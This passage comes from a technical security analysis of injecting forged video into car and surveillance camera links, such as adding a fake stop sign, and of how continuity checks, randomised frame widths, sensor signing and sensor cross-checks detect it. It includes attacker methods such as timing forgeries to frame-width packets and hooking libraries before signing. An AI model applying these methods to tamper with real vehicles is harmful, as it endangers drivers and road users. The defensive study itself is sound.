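| SANA-Streaming | RTX 5090 | Yes | More than 1,150 ms |

(The first figure adds the 10.1 milliseconds that Zhou and colleagues give for finding the vehicle to the 1.52 they give as the total, which can only cover the remaining steps.)

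If an attacker switched a car's camera feed from live video to edited video that lagged by 576 milliseconds, the scene would freeze for more than half a second or, at 50 km/h, jump back by 8 metres. A continuity check could detect either. The delay matters much less in an empty corridor, where the scene looked the same half a second ago, or in an identity check, where the edited video can run from the beginning of the session. Current editing models are therefore a greater threat to fixed cameras and identity checks than to cars.

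JoyAI-Video-Edit also did worse at adding objects than at removing them, and the attacker needs to add a fake stop sign. Another AI model, used as the judge, gave it 2.97 out of 5 for adding objects and 4.06 for removing them. Xiao and colleagues measured how well the videos followed instructions and how good they looked, but not whether the edits would pass a continuity check.

These models also redraw the whole picture. They compress each group of frames and then rebuild it, which loses fine detail. For SANA-Streaming, Zhao and colleagues report a reconstruction quality of 32.14 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6 brightness levels per pixel before any editing. The rebuilt frames may therefore have different noise from the camera's original frames. An attacker could limit this by using the edited pixels only where the scene needs to change.

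The remaining delay comes partly from design choices, and using smaller groups of frames would reduce it. Such systems may also become easier to build. *Streaming Video Editing with Easy Adaptation* (2026) studies how to transfer editing skills from an offline model to a live one without retraining the live one. A delay below 50 milliseconds would still require a large improvement, since JoyAI-Video-Edit's main editing step alone takes 185 milliseconds.

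### Why consistency is harder from a moving car

One objection to the evasion argument is that a forgery is harmless unless it changes something important in the scene. To make a car stop, for example, the forged frames must contain something the car would react to. This seems to guarantee a difference for a detector to find.

The objection has some force, but the attacker's change need not be abnormal. A stop sign, for example, makes cars stop but is a normal part of the road. The change can also be small in the image, as long as it greatly alters what the frame means. As the earlier example showed, a red patch that covers 1 per cent of a frame affects the colour histogram so little that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

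A moving camera makes the attacker's task harder and can leave evidence of the injection. Suppose a bump tilts the camera by a fifth of a degree between two frames. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, the whole image moves up or down by about 5 pixels. An attacker who has seen only the previous frame cannot know this, so the false sign stays where it was while the road and buildings move. If this happens repeatedly, the sign will seem to shake one frame later than everything else.

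That kind of flaw could accumulate over an attack, like the slight errors in the second row of the earlier table. A detector could use it only by comparing the sign's movement with that of its immediate surroundings. Peri and Wool's optical-flow check averages over the whole picture, so it would probably miss the flaw. The evidence also weakens on a smooth road, and it disappears if the attacker can alter the current frame in time.

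Light and traffic cause further problems for the attacker. A real sign darkens in the shadow of a bridge, blurs when the camera shakes, and disappears behind a passing lorry. A person would easily spot a pasted sign that stays bright and sharp or shows through the lorry. The car's software would detect it only if someone had built a check for it. The attacker can also choose a quiet, evenly lit stretch of road.

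A second camera adds a check that an attacker can't pass just by making one video smooth. If two forward-facing cameras sit 30 centimetres apart, with focal lengths of 1,500 pixels, a sign 20 metres away appears 22.5 pixels further to one side in one picture than in the other. At 50 metres, the shift is 9 pixels. An attacker who controls only one camera's link can add the sign to only one picture, while one who controls both links has to get the shift right in every frame, because a sign in the same place in both pictures would appear to be infinitely far away.

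The cruise control tests give some idea of how much an independent camera helps. The attack succeeded in 82.6 per cent of runs when the emergency braking system used the same falsified images as the cruise control, and in 48.7 per cent when the braking system had its own camera, which the attacker could not reach. The emergency brakes came on in every run with the separate camera, but in almost half of them the car was already too close to stop.

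## What can be added to a check on image content?

An attacker who keeps injected frames consistent with the live video can pass a check on image content, because the live video contains nearly everything needed to make a good forgery. A defender can make forgery harder by requiring something that earlier frames do not contain. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Addition | What the attacker then needs | What the defender has to change |
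|---|---|---|
| Random changes to a camera setting | The current setting, in time to match it | Add a device that sends commands to the camera |
| Authentication at the sensor | The secret key, or a way to alter the data before the sensor signs it | The sensor and the chip that receives its data |
| Comparison with other sensors | A matching forgery in each sensor's data | Add software that compares sensors, on links the attacker cannot all reach |

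### Changing the frame width at random

Peri and Wool built an active defence that picks a random width for every frame, orders the camera to use it, and checks the width of the frame that arrives. With b random bits per frame, the possible widths in pixels are:

W = 1,936 − 2k, where k is a whole number from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1

The widths go down in steps of two because the sensor's colour filters repeat every two pixels. Three bits give eight widths, from 1,936 to 1,922, so the picture never loses more than about 0.7 per cent of its width.

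The camera sometimes applies a new width one frame late, so the check accepts either of the last two widths requested. An attacker who injects full frames of one fixed width has to match at least one of them. In theory, the check catches each false frame with a probability of:

P = (1 − 1/2ᵇ)²

The table compares this prediction with the results of road tests.

| Random bits per frame | Predicted detection rate | False frames caught |
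|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 294 of 1,764 (17%) |
| 2 | 56% | 461 of 1,067 (43%) |
| 3 | 77% | 762 of 1,040 (73%) |

The results hardly varied between day and night or between city streets and highways, as expected, since the check ignores the scene. They fell short of the prediction at every setting, and Peri and Wool do not explain why. They also do not report how often genuine frames failed the check. A camera that took two frames to change its frame width would cause false alarms.

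With three bits, the longest undetected run was four frames, or 0.2 seconds at 20 Hz. But the camera in these tests ran at only 5 Hz, and at 20 Hz it might need several frames to carry out each command. If the check had to accept any of the last five widths instead of the last two, its theoretical detection rate would fall from 77 to 51 per cent, although an undetected run of 52 frames would still be very unlikely.

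Stripe and patch injection do not trigger this alarm, because the genuine camera still reports the frame's width. But if the attacker prepared the fake sign for the wrong width, it appears distorted. The receiver gets the frame as one long series of pixels and cuts it into rows. If the attacker prepared a band with rows of 1,936 pixels and the current width is 1,930, each row starts six pixels further right than the one above. After 135 rows, the picture has shifted 810 pixels sideways. The colours can change too, because pixels that spill into the next row land in a different part of the filter pattern. In one example, a red stop sign turned green.

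A forged band has the right width one time in eight. In about four minutes of simulated attacks with each method, the object detector never recognised the sign in more than three frames in a row, or 0.15 seconds at 20 Hz. That is far less than the 2.58 seconds that Peri and Wool consider necessary to stop a car, but slightly more than the 0.125 seconds that fooled the Mobileye device. The attacker can keep trying without setting off an alarm. By the run formula given earlier, three successes in a row would take 29 seconds on average, while eight in a row, about what the Tesla needed, would take 11 days. The defence is therefore much stronger in a car that responds only to signs that persist.

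Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker who reads the width requests can defeat the scheme by preparing eight versions of the forgery and sending the one that matches. They assume that the attacker cannot read these requests, but their own attack tool stops the camera with a command sent over the same control protocol. The attacker may not even need the requests, because each frame begins with a packet that contains its width. The rest of the frame takes about 19 milliseconds to cross a gigabit link, so someone forging a band halfway down the picture would have several milliseconds to choose the right version. The road tests did not include such an attacker.

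### Signing each frame at the sensor

With authentication, the sensor sends a short code with each frame, calculated from a secret key, the frame's number and its pixels. The receiver has the same key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Changing even one pixel makes the codes differ, so the check detects a small patch as reliably as a fully replaced frame. A replayed frame still has a valid code, but the receiver rejects it because its number has already been used.

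Jang proposes protecting the link between sensor and processor in this way and also encrypting it. The two components would first prove their identities to each other, which would block adapters, already sold openly, that convert any HDMI video into a signal a phone accepts as its own camera's. A protected part of the processor would then add a digital signature to the finished file. Anyone could check this signature with a public key, whereas checking the codes on the link requires the secret key.

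The code adds very little data, but calculating it takes substantial computation. Jang's prototype needed about ten million clock cycles for a frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels, or roughly four per pixel. Video at 30 frames a second would need 300 million cycles a second, more than the design could reach on its programmable chip. Jang concluded that live video needs dedicated circuits, but did not measure what they would cost.

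The key also needs protection. Jang recounts that the security company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the software inside Canon and Nikon cameras, which allowed it to defeat their systems for proving that a photograph was original.

#### Why the signing has to happen early

Authentication protects data only after the authentication code is calculated. Shen and colleagues exploited this on a robot arm whose software signed and encrypted its messages. Their attack used an ordinary Linux setting to load a malicious library, which changed each message just before the security layer received it. The attack needed neither administrator rights nor the secret keys and succeeded in all 100 trials with the security layer on.

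The researchers also tested four statistical checks on the false joint data. When the data came straight from a robot simulator, three of the checks detected between 87 and 95 per cent of attacks. After the researchers added realistic vibration and made the positions, speeds and forces agree with one another, the same three checks detected between 0 and 13 per cent. The fourth detected almost nothing either time. These checks examined joint readings, not video, and the only images the researchers forged were still pictures of the finished task. But the results show the same contrast as the tests on driving video between naive attackers and those who keep their false data consistent.

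Shen and colleagues recommend that a trusted chip at the sensor sign each reading as it is taken, together with a counter that can only increase. They did not build this, but it would stop their attack, because the malicious library would receive data that already carried a signature. The receiver would also have to check the signature somewhere safe, or malicious software on the receiver could replace the image after the check.

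Surveillance cameras face a similar problem. In August 2026, ONVIF (2026), which sets common standards for network cameras, announced a near-final specification for signed video. According to ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on (Release Candidate)*, the camera signs the encoded video when creating it. The signature should reveal whether someone has swapped the footage on the network. It might not reveal a replay by the program that Nagothu and colleagues ran on the camera itself, if such a program could replace the frames before the camera signed them.

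#### What a valid signature cannot prove

A signature shows which sensor produced an image, but not whether the scene was real. A camera will sign an image of a fake stop sign held in front of the lens, or of one displayed on a television, as Nassi and colleagues did. A movement check may be more useful here, since PercepGuard caught stop signs displayed on a moving truck.

A counter also cannot reveal that someone has delayed the whole stream, because the numbers still arrive in order. To detect a delay, the receiver needs a signed capture time and a clock that agrees with the sensor's.

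### What the camera standards offer

For cameras that use CSI-2, the usual link between sensor and processor, manufacturers can now adopt a common security scheme. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes protection that runs from the sensor's chip to the processor's, regardless of the components between them. A sensor with little computing power can add authentication codes alone, while one with dedicated circuits can also encrypt the video.

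To save power and processing, a manufacturer can protect only part of each frame. This could be risky, because a fake stop sign can fit in about a tenth of the rows, and an attacker could put it in the unprotected part.

The framework's protection for camera commands arrived later. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024), in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements*, expected it by the end of 2024, but MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* gives the release date as December 2025. The protection includes optional encryption, which would also help an active defence by hiding its requests from the attacker. Updates planned for 2026 would halve the number of security exchanges needed before a camera can start sending protected video. Only alliance members can obtain the specifications, which makes it harder for outside researchers to look for flaws.

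Regulation gives manufacturers a reason to adopt such protection. Hawkes and Wietfeldt, who lead the alliance's security group, cite UN Regulation No. 155, which was binding for road vehicles sold in 64 countries by July 2024. Its examples of threats include unauthorised hardware on a vehicle's internal links and manipulation of sensor data.

None of this protects GigE Vision, the protocol that Peri and Wool attacked. Its standards body approved version 3.0 on 17 April 2026, according to A3's *GigE Vision*. The main change lets a camera write images directly into a computer's memory, at speeds that can reach or exceed 400 gigabits a second. Neither that summary nor the announcement in Vision Systems Design's *A3 Officially Releases GigE Vision 3.0, Opening New Possibilities in Machine Vision* (2026) mentions authentication or encryption. A manufacturer could send the video through a general-purpose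 secure connection such as TLS or IPsec. Peri and Wool call this defence more comprehensive than theirs but significantly more complex.

### Comparing the camera with other sensors

Data from a laser scanner or radar can contradict a false image without any secret key. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran OpenPilot in a simulator and made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres further away than it was. Without safety systems, every run ended in an accident. Automatic emergency brakes that used the same false distance prevented 19 per cent of the accidents, while brakes with independent, trustworthy data prevented all of them.

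Unlike that attack, which hid a danger, a fake stop sign makes the car respond to something that isn't there. Emergency brakes with their own sensor can stop a car when the camera misses something, but they cannot prevent it from stopping when the camera feed shows a fake sign. Peri and Wool therefore expect little help from other sensors in a car that follows the "safety first" rule of braking for any one confident detection.

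There is a good reason for a car to brake when either sensor reports an obstacle. Suppose two sensors each miss 5 per cent of real obstacles, and their misses are independent. The car would fail to brake for 0.25 per cent of real obstacles, compared with 9.75 per cent if it waited for both sensors to agree. Requiring agreement would make a fake obstacle harder to create, but the car would hit many more real ones.

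However, the car can use different rules for braking and for raising an alarm. It can slow down for the sign and still warn the driver that only the camera has detected it. The driver can then look at the road, see that there is no sign and keep going, which would defeat a thief who wants the car to stop. A driverless car could send the warning to a remote operator instead.

A warning may also be safer than an automatic response. When Chen and colleagues falsified both distance and steering data, a simulated driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents. Adding independent emergency brakes and limits on acceleration reduced this to 52 per cent. They attribute the drop to the brakes overriding the driver, but the rate was lower, at 38 per cent, with the limits and no emergency brakes.

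Whether the comparison helps depends on what the attacker fakes. A laser scanner should detect a solid object where a real stop sign stands, so empty space where the video shows a sign is suspicious. But if the attacker makes a real green light look red in the video, the scanner will still find a traffic light there, and the comparison won't reveal the change. The comparison would also cause some false alarms, because a scanner can miss a real sign that is distant or behind a branch.

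The other sensors' data also has to be safe from the attacker. In Peri and Wool's test car, the cameras, radars and laser scanner all send their data to the driving computer through an Ethernet switch. Someone who can intercept the camera's video there may be able to falsify the other data too. An attacker weakened PercepGuard in a similar way, by falsifying the speed data.

Shen and colleagues consider it impractical to forge matching live video for several cameras, but they also think checking every live feed in a place such as a warehouse would take too many resources. This may be less of a problem in a single car, since AD² compares three cameras in well under a millisecond.

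### What passive checks can still do

Passive checks remain useful in cars whose cameras cannot sign their images. Peri and Wool note that a manufacturer or owner could add their detectors to an existing car without changing the camera or the driving software. A device running the detectors could sit beside the driving computer and raise alarms, or sit in front of it and block suspicious frames. Blocking would achieve little with a continuity check, because such a check normally flags only the first false frame.

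Logging the scores is a less risky use of them, because a false alarm does not affect how the car drives. Three four-byte scores per frame at 20 Hz would take up less than a megabyte an hour. After a robbery, investigators could look for a jump in the scores just before the car stopped and another when the genuine video returned. Keeping a few frames from around each jump would let them see what the camera appeared to show.

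Passive checks can also find faults unrelated to an attack, though many cameras already have other safeguards for this. Image Sensors World's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Interface* (2021) reports that an earlier MIPI specification added a checksum to detect transmission errors and a counter to detect lost or repeated frames. An attacker can imitate both because neither uses a secret key. They can also miss a fault inside the sensor. If the sensor freezes but keeps sending the same picture with new frame numbers, the checksum and counter will look normal, but the MSE check will flag every repeated image.

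The MSE and histogram checks are also still worth running against careless attackers, even alongside a stronger defence, because they need only simple arithmetic on frames that the car already receives.
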